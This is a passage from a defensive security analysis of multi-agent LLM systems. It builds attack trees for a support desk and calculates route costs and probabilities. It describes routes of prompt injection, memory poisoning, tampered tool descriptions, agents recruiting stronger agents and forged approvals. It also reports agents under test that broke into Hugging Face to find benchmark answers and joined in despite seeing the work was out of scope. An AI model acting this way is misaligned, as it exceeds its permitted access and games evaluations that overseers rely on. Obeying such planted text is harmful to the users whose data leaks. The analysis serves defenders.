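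The set-up probably explains part of that difference. The second agent's instructions stated that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. They included a general direction to work "efficiently and securely", but didn't specify which requests to refuse. The second agent also received the bare command, while the document surrounded the command with demands in capital letters, such as an order to ignore all prior knowledge. A model may have refused the document because of those demands rather than the command's source, so the experiment can't fully separate trust in other agents from the effect of cleaner text.

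The leading models of late 2026 usually refuse a teammate who openly asks for something harmful. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in teams of two to five. In one group of tasks, a scripted teammate repeatedly urged the model to take an unsafe shortcut. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted in 93% to 98% of these tests, while two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Ultra, resisted in 59% and 56%. Even models that did well against one difficult teammate approved more unsafe actions under collective pressure in larger teams.

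This revises the 2025 result for open requests, at least for the best models. But an attacker has no reason to make a request look harmful. In February 2026, researchers attacked working agents in a study called *Agents of Chaos*, which has the same title as the survey of attacks in the previous section. The agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious, such as requests for their configuration files. One agent gave a researcher a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to her or him. On the desk, a request for a customer's order history would look just as ordinary.

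An attacker can also supply false information instead of giving instructions. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this on Claude Code and Codex, two coding products in which a strong model, the orchestrator, can hand work to cheaper sub-agents. They asked 180 questions about fictional events and put the answers in a folder of files, along with forged records that supported a wrong answer. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

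| Product and forgery | Wrong answers when the orchestrator read the files | When a weaker sub-agent read them | When an equally strong sub-agent read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a note by a supposed senior archivist | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, a note by a supposed senior archivist | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

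Files with explicit instructions to the reader failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. The last column shows that delegation to an equally strong model did almost no harm, which suggests that the weaker reader caused most of the errors. When Claude Code's orchestrator opened the combined forgeries itself, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 runs. The weaker sub-agent's summaries mentioned the problem in only 96, so the orchestrator often had no warning.

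These results depend on which forgery is used. When it was instead a notice that the earlier record had been amended, the Codex orchestrator gave the wrong answer 172 times out of 180 without delegating anything. The attack failed in a code repository, where the truth was easy to look up. A wrong answer is not itself an unauthorised action, but it could lead to one on the desk if the mail agent reported that two accounts belonged to the same customer and the records agent accepted this. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the attack would not use any.

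Narrow tools can stop a delegated request even when the model would comply, provided none of a tool's options lets it do much more than its intended job. *The Dark Side of LLMs* replaced the terminal with a tool that only tested network connections for three of its models. The second agent took the network address from the request and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. When the replacement was a file-search program with an option to run other programs, the attack worked on all three models again.

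Another approach is to track authority from agent to agent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that carries the original user's authority along with the task, narrows it at each delegation and checks every request against what has already happened in the session. One evaluation inserted the attacker's tool call directly, to test the checks without depending on whether a model had been fooled. Across 949 pairings of a legitimate task with an attack, the system reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

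### Instructions left in memory

On the route through shared memory, the mail agent writes the text (leaf w) and the records agent obeys it later (leaf r). The attacker gains the permissions of whichever agent reads the text, and doesn't need to be connected to the system then.

In the survey *Agents of Chaos*, 31 of the 34 attacks on memory or knowledge bases take effect when an agent retrieves the text, so a test that ends with the first conversation would miss most of them. Getting the text into memory can be easy. Chu cites the MINJA attack, which plants entries in memory through ordinary queries, without direct access, and succeeds in 98.2% of attempts. That figure corresponds only to w, and the theft also requires r and a way to get the data out.

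The survey rated two tested defences as giving limited protection against AgentPoison, an attack that plants text in an agent's knowledge base. One filters out improbable text, and the other rephrases the agent's queries. A more reliable measure for the desk would be to let the mail agent save only fixed fields, such as a case number and a category. The records agent would lose some context, but a category chosen from a list cannot contain an instruction.

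Recovering from an attack takes more than deleting the attacker's mail, because copies may survive in summaries, plans and delegated tasks, or in new agents that inherited the memory. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, notes that researchers have studied recovery much less than how attacks spread. Of the 452 safeguards in *Agents of Chaos*, only 16 repair a compromised system or help it recover.

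### Tampered tools and plug-ins

An attacker who tampers with a tool description (leaf t) can reach the records agent directly, without having to fool a mail agent or a coordinator. The attacker must first control something at the supplier, which is harder than sending an email. But the attacker also gains more, because the description sits in the agent's context beside all its other tools. For example, a currency converter's description could contain an instruction to use the agent's mail tool. If several agents load the same converter, the instruction reaches all of them.

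In the most common pattern in *Agents of Chaos*, which accounts for 33 of its 284 attacks, the attacker inserts something into a tool's description or input format, and it takes effect when an agent selects or calls the tool. Another 51 attacks use skills, which are packages of instructions and files that agents load for particular jobs, or other parts of the software supply chain.

The hash check from the previous section catches a description that changes after approval. A supplier's signature adds evidence of who made the tool, but a signed tool can still be malicious. In one case of a poisoned description, the original study tested a model-based filter, and the survey rated its protection as limited. Giving the agent fewer tools helps regardless of what the description contains. The records agent has no mail tool of its own, so a tampered description alone cannot make it send the records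 out.

### Forged messages and borrowed names

An attacker who can write to the channel between two agents does not have to fool the sender. Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers intercepted and rewrote messages without compromising either agent. The desk's tree has no leaf for this attack, on the assumption that all four agents run inside one program that outsiders cannot write to. If the company moved the records agent to another firm's servers, the tree would need that leaf.

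Sometimes an attacker only has to change the name an agent displays. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator works with four sub-agents, one of which has a risky goal. They varied the model name, capability tier or family that each sub-agent displayed, without changing the underlying model. In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning script would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to a sub-agent labelled as a member of its own model family, although that sub-agent came from a different one. The sub-agent that did belong to the orchestrator's family only inspected the script, and a third checked the work after the deletion.

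Across 16 agent systems, swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response. When another sub-agent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72% of cases on average. However, the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of nearly 28,000 runs. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences tested. Checking before acting helped only where the software running the agents returned enough evidence to check.

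Forged signals can also come from ordinary software. Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the browser, waits for the user's click before starting one of nine built-in tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found the agent did not check whether the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge a click and make the agent read the user's Gmail. If the user had turned on the "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

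Signatures help if the tool verifies them itself, whatever the model concludes. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that receive a claim of approval, for example for a $100 expense, and can request the payment. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool checked each proof in ordinary code and carried out none of these requests. This was expected, because the check was designed to reject every invalid proof, but the request rates show how often it was needed.

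A valid signature proves who approved a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. If one signer can approve an action alone, an attacker who compromises that signer can approve it too. If the rule requires any two of three signers, the attacker must compromise two. In an attack tree, this rule replaces the single leaf for a compromised approver with an OR node over the three possible pairs of signers, each pair joined by an AND.

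### Credentials that cover too much

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes two threats that involve credentials. In the first, which is the desk's leaf c, the attacker steals a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it, and uses it from elsewhere. In the second, the attacker controls a sub-agent whose authority is broader than its task, so the damage extends beyond the task. On the desk, this excess authority is always present, and all seven routes depend on it.

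Both threats become smaller if the company issues a fresh credential for each case, valid for a short time and for one customer's record. Ordinary software would have to choose the customer, using the identity that the company has already checked, because text in an email could lead the coordinator to request a credential for the wrong person. *Delegation Without Trust* also requires that the authority behind every step be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a human, which would expose any credential that doesn't correspond to a customer's case.

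The attack tree needs another branch if agents can create other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks a permission, so it creates a new agent that has it and delegates the forbidden action. A defender who checked only the first agent's tools would miss this. In long tasks, withdrawing a permission also has to interrupt agents already at work, because a check at the start of the task cannot catch a later change.

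### Two chains across several boundaries

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, demonstrated a delegated attack in 2025 on Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. Costello instructed a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful agents for a malicious task. As The Hacker News (2025) reports, an attacker could use this to copy sensitive company data, change records and escalate privileges. As a branch, it looks like this:

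- An attacker copies or changes protected records (AND, in order)
  - A low-privilege agent obeys the attacker's text
  - That agent finds and recruits a more powerful one
  - The more powerful agent carries out the task

Costello told The Hacker News that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings, one of which grouped agents into teams and let them find each other. AppOmni recommends isolating agents by duty, which blocks the recruitment, and supervised execution, which gives a person the chance to stop the final action. Neither depends on the first agent recognising the malicious text.

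Costello later found another way into ServiceNow's agents, called BodySnatcher. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) reports that a flawed integration let an attacker use the agents to take over accounts. The entry point was a fault in conventional software, so an attack tree that began only with injected text would not include it.

The second chain was a real intrusion, and AI agents were the attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitGym. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and, as Fortune (2026) describes, were looking for answers that would help them pass. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models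 or datasets. The security company Elastic summarises the technical timeline that Hugging Face published later, from which the branch follows:

- Outside agents reach internal data and systems (AND, in order)
  - A malicious dataset makes the loading program reveal local files, including secrets
  - A malicious template makes the same program run the intruders' code
  - The code collects credentials for the cloud service and the cluster of machines
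  - The credentials open further systems

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly five days. The attacked loader was ordinary software, not an LLM agent, but the boundaries resemble the desk's. Content from a stranger reached a privileged program whose environment held credentials for much more than loading a dataset.

An incident record gives the order in which things happened, but an earlier step may not have been necessary for a later one. The revealed files included the loader's source code, and reading it may have helped the intruders run their own code. If they could have done so without reading it, the first leaf does not belong in the minimal route, and preventing it would not have stopped them. An analyst who turns an incident into a branch has to check whether each step was necessary.

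The intrusion also suggests that the list of attackers should include agents with no malicious purpose. OpenAI says its agents had none, yet they planned and combined steps as a hostile intruder would. A tree for accidents would not cover them, because it is built on the assumption that nobody is planning. The agents also influenced each other. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis by the evaluator METR, which found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was out of scope, partly from "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

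### Well-tested and thinly tested routes

The survey *Agents of Chaos*, which covers sources up to July 2026, gives a rough measure of how much evidence there is for each kind of route. It sorts attacks by their decisive mechanism, so it counts an attack as multi-agent only if the interaction between agents was central to it.

| Main mechanism | Distinct attacks | Sources, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
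| Tools and their descriptions | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection | 57 | 38 |
| Skills and software supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and knowledge bases | 34 | 21 |
| One agent to another | 18 | 12 |

These numbers measure how much attention researchers give each route, not how often attackers use it. There is less evidence on defences. The survey found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack, and in 382 of them nobody had evaluated the safeguard. In the other 278, the survey rated protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

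Yang and colleagues looked only at multi-agent systems and also found uneven evidence. For escalation of authority through delegation, they list ten established works (peer-reviewed or cited at least ten times) and nine newer ones. For attacks that exhaust shared resources or disrupt the software controlling the agents, they found one established work with direct evidence. They consider two delegation problems unsolved: preserving a request's purpose and limits when agents rephrase it, and withdrawing authority after it has spread.

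They also warn against treating every failure in a multi-agent system as a multi-agent failure. A prompt injection that would also have worked on a single agent is little evidence about delegation. Researchers need to remove the link between the agents and see whether the attack still works. Wang and Mannby did something close to this when they had the orchestrator read the files itself and then tried a sub-agent of equal strength.

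Evidence is scarcest for slow attacks that cross from one agent to another. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu sorted them by the part of the system they concern and by how long the attack takes. Some papers fit in several categories, so there were 144 entries. Only nine covered attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model and also concerned multi-agent coordination, the wider ecosystem or governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count is uncertain, but none of the benchmarks in the survey tested such attacks.

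On the desk, m and t are therefore based on much published testing. Results for d vary with the model, the wording of the request and the tool behind it. Researchers have shown that w can succeed almost every time, but there is much less evidence on r when one agent writes the note and another reads it.

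## Calculating which routes succeed

In the formula for the support desk's tree, each leaf is true if its step works and false if it fails:

Root = (((m AND d) OR (m AND w AND r) OR t) AND (e OR f)) OR c

Eight leaves can work or fail in 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the attacker gets the records in 191 of them. Most of these include steps that the attacker did not need. For example, the attack succeeds if m, d, t and e all work, but t and e would have been enough. A route leaves out such unneeded steps. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) calls routes minimal attacks. In a tree without defences or fixed orders, an extra working step never makes an attack fail, so each of the 191 combinations is either a route or a route plus unneeded steps.

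The analyst finds the desk's seven routes by working up the tree. At an OR node, the analyst pools the routes of all the children. At an AND node, the analyst forms every combination that takes one route from each child.

- The records agent fetches the records: {m, d}, {m, w, r} or {t}.
- The records reach the attacker: {e} or {f}.
- Both happen: 3 × 2 = 6 routes, from {m, d, e} to {t, f}.
- The stolen credential adds a seventh, {c}.

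Lists of routes grow quickly because the number of routes multiplies at AND nodes. A tree with ten objectives that must all succeed, and three alternative techniques for each, has only 30 leaves but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Analysts therefore prefer to calculate directly on the tree.

### Cost and skill from the bottom up

The calculation needs a value for each leaf of the desk's attack tree. The values below are invented for illustration, but a real assessment would take them from tests, incident records or expert judgement.

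| Leaf | Step | Probability | Cost to attacker | Skill, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | Mail agent obeys hidden text | 0.3 | $200 | 2 |
| d | Coordinator passes the request on and records agent runs it | 0.5 | $100 | 2 |
| w | Mail agent writes the text to memory | 0.6 | $50 | 2 |
| r | Records agent later obeys it | 0.5 | $150 | 3 |
| t | Records agent obeys a tampered tool description | 0.05 | $5,000 | 4 |
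| e | Data leaves by mail | 0.8 | $0 | 1 |
| f | Data leaves in a link | 0.5 | $50 | 2 |
| c | Attacker uses a stolen credential | 0.02 | $3,000 | 1 |

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) shows when an analyst can calculate the root's value by combining the leaves' values level by level. Each quantity needs one rule for OR nodes and another for AND nodes. To find the cost of the cheapest attack, the analyst takes the minimum of the children's costs at an OR node and their sum at an AND node, as Schneier did for the safe.

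On the desk, the direct request costs $200 + $100 = $300, the route through memory costs $400 and the tampered description costs $5,000, so the direct request is the cheapest way to make the records agent fetch the records. Getting them out by mail adds no cost. The cost at the root is therefore $300, since the alternative, the credential, costs $3,000.

The skill needed at an OR node is also the minimum of its children's values, but at an AND node it is the maximum. Skill doesn't add up as money does, because somebody who can carry out the hardest step can carry out the easier ones too. The easiest route through the agents needs skill 2, and using a bought credential needs only skill 1, so {c} is the route that needs the least skill, although it costs ten times as much as the cheapest one. A customer with no technical ability might buy the credential if they had the money, while one with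 a little ability and no money would write emails.

This method visits each node once, so it stays fast even when there are a huge number of routes. It gives the same answer as checking every route only if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Costs meet this condition because adding $200 to the cheaper of two options gives the same result as adding $200 to both and then taking the cheaper.

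Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defending against every attack as an example of a quantity that fails the test, so choosing what to block needs its own calculation. The natural rules seem to be a sum at OR nodes, since the defender must block every alternative, and a minimum at AND nodes, since blocking one step is enough. Suppose that preventing t costs the company 5 units, and preventing e and preventing f cost 4 each. For the part of the tree with the routes {t, e} and {t, f}, calculating on the tree gives min(5, 4 + 4) = 5. Calculating from the list gives 4 for each route, a total of 8. The tree's answer is right here because preventing t blocks both routes, whereas the list total includes a separate defence for each.

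### The likeliest route and the chance that any route works

The probability of a single route is the product of its leaves' probabilities.

| Route | Probability | Cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| {m, d, e} | 0.120 | $300 | 2 |
| {m, d, f} | 0.075 | $350 | 2 |
| {m, w, r, e} | 0.072 | $400 | 3 |
| {m, w, r, f} | 0.045 | $450 | 3 |
| {t, e} | 0.040 | $5,000 | 4 |
| {t, f} | 0.025 | $5,050 | 4 |
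| {c} | 0.020 | $3,000 | 1 |

The best route, {m, d, e}, succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. The analyst finds this figure by multiplying probabilities at AND nodes and taking the maximum at OR nodes.

The probability that at least one of the seven routes works is higher. Adding up the table gives 0.397, which is too much because several routes can work at once and the sum counts those cases repeatedly. The correct rule for an OR node with independent children is to multiply their chances of failing and subtract the result from 1. Since both branches that start with a mail need m, it is safest to rewrite them first as m AND (d OR (w AND r)), so that m appears only once. The calculation then runs:

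1. w and r both work: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
2. d works, or w and r do: 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.
3. m works as well: 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195.
4. That happens, or t works: 1 − 0.805 × 0.95 ≈ 0.235.
5. e or f works: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.
6. The records agent fetches the records and they get out: 0.235 × 0.9 ≈ 0.212.
7. That happens, or c works: 1 − 0.788 × 0.98 ≈ 0.227.

The same figure comes from adding up the probabilities of the 191 successful combinations. In symbols, with p for a leaf's probability and A for the set of leaves that work:

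P(root) = Σ over successful A of [ Π over leaves in A of p × Π over the other leaves of (1 − p) ]

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that this total does not fit Mauw and Oostdijk's scheme, because it sums over all successful sets instead of only the minimal ones. An analyst can still calculate it from the bottom up, but at each OR node must subtract the probability that both children succeed, which is easy to calculate when the children are independent but difficult when they share steps.

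A company that asks "how likely is an attack?" could receive either 0.12 or 0.227. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, discuss how to specify such a question so that it has only one answer. For the desk, the main choices concern what the attacker can try:

- **An attacker who commits to one route** succeeds with probability 0.12 at best. This figure shows which route a well-informed attacker would choose.
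- **An attacker who tries every step once** succeeds with probability 0.227. This figure measures the desk's total exposure.
- **An attacker with less than $1,000** can afford only the four routes that start with a mail, and succeeds by at least one of them with probability 0.195 × 0.9 ≈ 0.176.

The probability of a theft within a year also depends on how many people attack and how often, so none of these figures measures it. If one attacker tried every route in each of ten independent campaigns, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.773¹⁰, or about 92%. Sending the same text to the same model ten times would probably raise the chance less, because the model may well respond the same way each time. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 92%.

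### A step that appears in two places

If the analyst had not rewritten the formula and had worked up the tree as drawn, m would have appeared in two branches. The direct request has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the route through memory 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. Treating these as independent gives 0.265 for fetching the records, instead of 0.235, and 0.254 for the root, instead of 0.227. These results are too high because the calculation lets m fail in one branch and succeed in the other, when in fact both branches fail together if the mail agent ignores the hidden text.

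Treating all seven routes in the table as independent is less accurate, because they also share d, e, f and t. It gives 0.338, about 50% higher than the true figure.

Repetition of an attack step below an AND node causes errors in the other direction. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. A forged badge opens both and costs $100. The intruder can also distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. Working up the tree, an analyst picks the cheaper option at each barrier and gets $30 + $80 = $110. But one badge is enough for both barriers, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

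The same mistake affects probabilities in a tree of this shape. With the leaf values that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use (0.1 and 0.6 for the separate steps and 0.05 for the shared one), the attack succeeds with probability 0.107, but treating the two barriers as independent gives 0.090. Underestimating the probability is the more dangerous error for a defender because it makes the system look safer than it is.

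The minimum cost calculated for the desk is correct even though m appears twice. The two copies are in alternative branches, and the minimum is taken from only one branch, so the cost of m is counted at most once.

The diagram alone may not show whether a repeated label means the same event, because that depends on the system. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of three doors that open with the same key. Three copies of "open door" count as one if the analyst wants to know whether an intruder can get in, but as three if the analyst wants to know how long it takes. Mauw and Oostdijk therefore let a step occur more than once in an attack, whereas the true-or-false reading counts it once.

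The right figure for the desk depends on how many mails the attacker sends. If one mail contains the hidden text, the mail agent either obeys it or doesn't, and the figure is 0.227. If the attacker sends one mail aimed at the coordinator and another aimed at shared memory, and the mail agent's responses to them are independent, the attacker has two chances and the figure is 0.254. In practice, the same model and spam filter handle both mails, so the true figure is probably between 0.227 and 0.254.

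### Conditioning and decision diagrams

Rewriting the formula removed the second m, but some formulas can't be rewritten so that every leaf appears only once. One example is the rule that any two of three signers can approve an action. If an attacker compromises each signer independently with probability 0.1, the chance of compromising at least two is 0.028. Treating the three possible pairs as independent gives 0.030, which is too high because each signer belongs to two pairs.

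Considering separately the cases where m works and where it fails, which is called conditioning, always solves this problem. Within each case, both copies of m have the same outcome. If m works, the attacker obtains the records with probability 0.609. If m fails, only t and c remain as starting points, and the probability is 0.064. Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.609 + 0.7 × 0.064 ≈ 0.227.

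The drawback is that the number of cases doubles with each shared step. Twenty shared steps would require more than a million cases, many of them leading to the same remaining problem. A binary decision diagram avoids this repetition by merging situations that have the same future. The diagram asks about one leaf at a time, in a fixed order. This is the desk's diagram, starting with m:

| Leaf | If it works, go to | If it fails, go to | Chance of success from here |
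|---|---|---|---|
| m | d | t | 0.227 |
| d | e | w | 0.609 |
| w | r | t | 0.315 |
| r | e | t | 0.483 |
| t | e | c | 0.064 |
| e | success | f | 0.902 |
| f | success | c | 0.510 |
| c | success | failure | 0.020 |

The analyst fills in the last column from the bottom. The chance at c is 0.02. At f, the attacker succeeds at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise falls back on c, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51. Each row needs only the rows below it, and the top row gives the attacker's overall chance of success. Three rows lead to t, but everything that follows t appears in the diagram only once.

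Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the same diagram can also be used to calculate the lowest attack cost and many other quantities. The cost at each row is the smaller of two numbers: the cost at the row reached if the attacker skips the step, and the cost of the step plus the cost at the row reached if the attacker takes it.

The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. The diagram for the desk needs eight rows, but in the worst case the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of leaves. The number of rows also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is a hard problem. In practice the diagrams are often small, and there are good rules of thumb for choosing an order.

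No method is likely to avoid the worst case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared nodes is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. The connection is easiest to see with a logic puzzle. The puzzle has n statements, each true or false, and rules such as "A is true or B is false". To turn it into an attack tree:

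1. Give each statement two leaves, one for "true" and one for "false".
2. Under an AND node at the root, put an OR node for each statement, with its two leaves as children.
3. Under the same AND node, put an OR node for each rule, with the leaves that would satisfy it as children.

Every route needs at least one leaf for each of the n statements, so it has at least n leaves. A route with exactly n leaves exists only when the puzzle has a solution, and its leaves give that solution. The problem is hard because rules share leaves, so choosing "A is true" affects every rule that mentions A. If each leaf had only one parent, the choices would not interfere and the bottom-up rules would solve the tree immediately.

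In many real trees, steps are shared only within one branch, so only that branch needs the harder calculation. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call a node a module if nothing below it connects to the rest of the tree except through that node. The desk's node "the records agent fetches the records" is a module because m occurs only below it. The analyst can calculate its value, 0.235, by conditioning or with a small diagram, replace the whole branch with a single leaf of that value, and use the simple rules for the rest. If the support staff also relied on the mail agent to check who was asking for a database password, the credential branch could depend on m too, and the module would have to include the whole tree.

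### Different steps that tend to fail together

Removing repeated leaves does not make the remaining ones independent. On the desk, d and r both require the records agent to follow text from a stranger, and both involve the same model. Suppose the model follows either both kinds of text or neither. The route through memory then adds nothing to the attacker's chances when the direct request has failed, and the probability for the root drops from 0.227 to 0.190.

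Dependence between steps on the same route helps the attacker. If the mail agent and the records agent run the same model, text that works on one may well work on the other. Separate tests of each agent might give 0.3 for m and 0.5 for d, and multiplying these gives 0.15 for both steps. But if every text that works on the mail agent also works on the records agent, both steps succeed with probability 0.3. Multiplying is exact when the company measures each later step only in cases where the earlier steps have succeeded. The desk's invented values are defined this way, so 0.5 for d is the chance that the request goes through once the mail agent has followed the attacker's text.

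*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event for every combination of the events it depends on. The system studied used a vote among three copies of a hazard-detecting agent. Voting protected the system against its weakest copy but did not clearly beat the best one. Shared mistakes could explain this result, but so could one copy being much better than the others. A second agent that checks the first is therefore a weaker defence than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, unless tests show that the two fail on different inputs.

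Bayesian networks can represent everything in the desk's tree and more, but they require more estimates. To make r depend on d, the company would have to estimate r separately for when d works and when d fails.

### Scores instead of probabilities

Many assessments rate each step as low, moderate or high instead of using probabilities. Van hamme and colleagues take the highest rating among the alternatives for each objective, since the attacker will choose the easiest. They then take the lowest of these ratings, since all the objectives must succeed. If the desk's company rated hiding text in a mail as moderate and sending data out by mail as high, theft through the agents would be rated moderate.

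This minimum of maximums is easy to calculate and explain, and experts can discuss every rating. It also handles shared steps correctly, because the maximum or minimum of two equal ratings is the same rating, so counting m twice changes nothing. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method is correct for shared nodes whenever both rules have this property and adding an alternative that contains an existing attack plus further steps does not change the result. The desk's skill figures meet both conditions for the same reason.

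The second condition matters for some measures that look similar. Suppose the analyst wants the highest difficulty of any route and takes the maximum at both OR and AND nodes. In the tree a OR (a AND b), with a rated 1 and b rated 2, the only route is {a}, so the answer should be 1. The bottom-up method returns 2 because it counts b, which no route needs.

Minimum-of-maximum scoring does not reflect the number of alternative routes. If there were five independent ways to make the desk's records agent fetch the wrong records, each with probability 0.3, at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, compared with 0.3 for a single way. The score is moderate in both cases, so a company that closed four of the five would see no improvement in its score, although it had removed most of the risk. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate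 paths interact. They add a second view that covers all feasible entry points together, and describe it as a partial remedy.

The rule can also overstate risk because it ignores the length of a route. With the desk's probabilities, it would give both {m, d, e} and {m, w, r, e} a value of 0.3, the probability of their least likely step, but their actual probabilities are 0.12 and 0.072. These two errors can cancel out, but they need not. Such scores are therefore better for finding the easiest way in than for comparing two systems or estimating how much a defence would help.

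### What a fixed order adds

The calculations so far ignored the order of steps, which affects how long an attack takes but not the desk's costs or probabilities. Jhawar and colleagues express order by representing each attack as a small graph with a start, an end and a labelled arrow for every step. A sequential AND joins its children's graphs end to end. An ordinary AND places them side by side between the same start and end, so the attacker can work on them in any order or at the same time.

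Their example is a file server with two routes to administrator rights. The first is a chain of three steps in which the attacker uploads a list of trusted machines, uses that trust to run commands, and then exploits a memory error to become administrator. On the second, the attacker exploits memory errors in two parts of the login software, in either order, so the two arrows run in parallel. A plain list of the leaves in each route would not show this difference.

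The time a chain takes is the sum of the times of its steps, while parallel branches take as long as the slowest one. In the desk example, {m, w, r, e} is a chain. If the mail agent saves the text within an hour but the records agent returns to the case only two weeks later, the theft takes at least two weeks. Deleting old notes every week would interrupt it, but an analyst who looked only at the probabilities would miss this.

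Under Jhawar and colleagues' strict definition of a sequence, everything in one part must finish before anything in the next part begins. This matters when an analyst splits a leaf, such as dividing the desk's leaf f into "the attacker sets up a web server" and "the mail client fetches the link". The attacker then could not set up the server until the records agent had fetched the records, although the server could have been ready for months. To avoid this, the analyst should move the server setup outside the sequence.

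Combining shared steps with ordering creates a further problem. In the sequence "a or b, then b or c", an attacker who does a and then c succeeds. Under the strict definition used by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the attack fails if the attacker also does b, because b belongs to both stages and cannot come before itself. An extra step can therefore make a successful attack fail, which never happens in trees without order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left efficient calculation for trees with both features as an open problem. The desk's tree has both, but it is small enough for an analyst to list the seven routes and time each one.

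### What a defence node means

An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures to the formula. According to Kordy and colleagues, an attack step with a defence attached succeeds if the attack works and the defence does not. With a filter for hidden instructions, the desk's first step becomes:

m AND NOT filter

The attacker may have an answer to the filter, such as rewording the text, so the tree can attach an attack to the defence:

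m AND NOT (filter AND NOT rewording)

Attacks and defences can alternate through many rounds. In Kordy and colleagues' data centre example, the company introduces passwords, attackers guess them from dictionaries, the company requires stronger passwords, and employees write these on notes that an intruder can find.

Defences also change the definition of a route. In one of Kordy and colleagues' readings, a route includes both the steps that the attacker must take and the defences that must be absent. The desk's {m, d, e} then becomes two routes: m, d and e, which succeeds only if there is no filter, and m, d, e and rewording, which succeeds with or without one.

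True-or-false formulas can only represent a defence that works completely or not at all, but all present filters for prompt injection work partly. Kordy and colleagues also allow intermediate values. If the levels are ineffective, partly effective and fully effective, AND takes the minimum, OR takes the maximum, and NOT swaps the two extremes and leaves the middle level unchanged. A partly effective filter therefore reduces a fully effective attack to a partly effective one. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which applies attack-defence trees to a healthcare system, similarly treats a defence as making a step harder instead of removing the step from the tree.

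A filter that stops a share q of the texts that would have fooled the mail agent reduces m from 0.3 to 0.3 × (1 − q). This share can differ from the filter's detection rate over all malicious mails. A filter might catch 90% of malicious mails in a test, but if most of those were clumsy attempts that would not have fooled the agent anyway, m could fall by much less than 90%.

Kordy and colleagues report in their survey that for a wide class of readings, including the true-or-false one, attack-defence trees are no harder to compute than attack trees. Choosing between defences takes more work because there are many possible combinations. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), the defender chooses a set of defences and the attacker chooses a set of steps, and the outcome depends on both choices. With ten possible defences, a company has 1,024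 sets to choose from, and the attacker's best route may be different for each.

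## Measuring the steps and checking the tree

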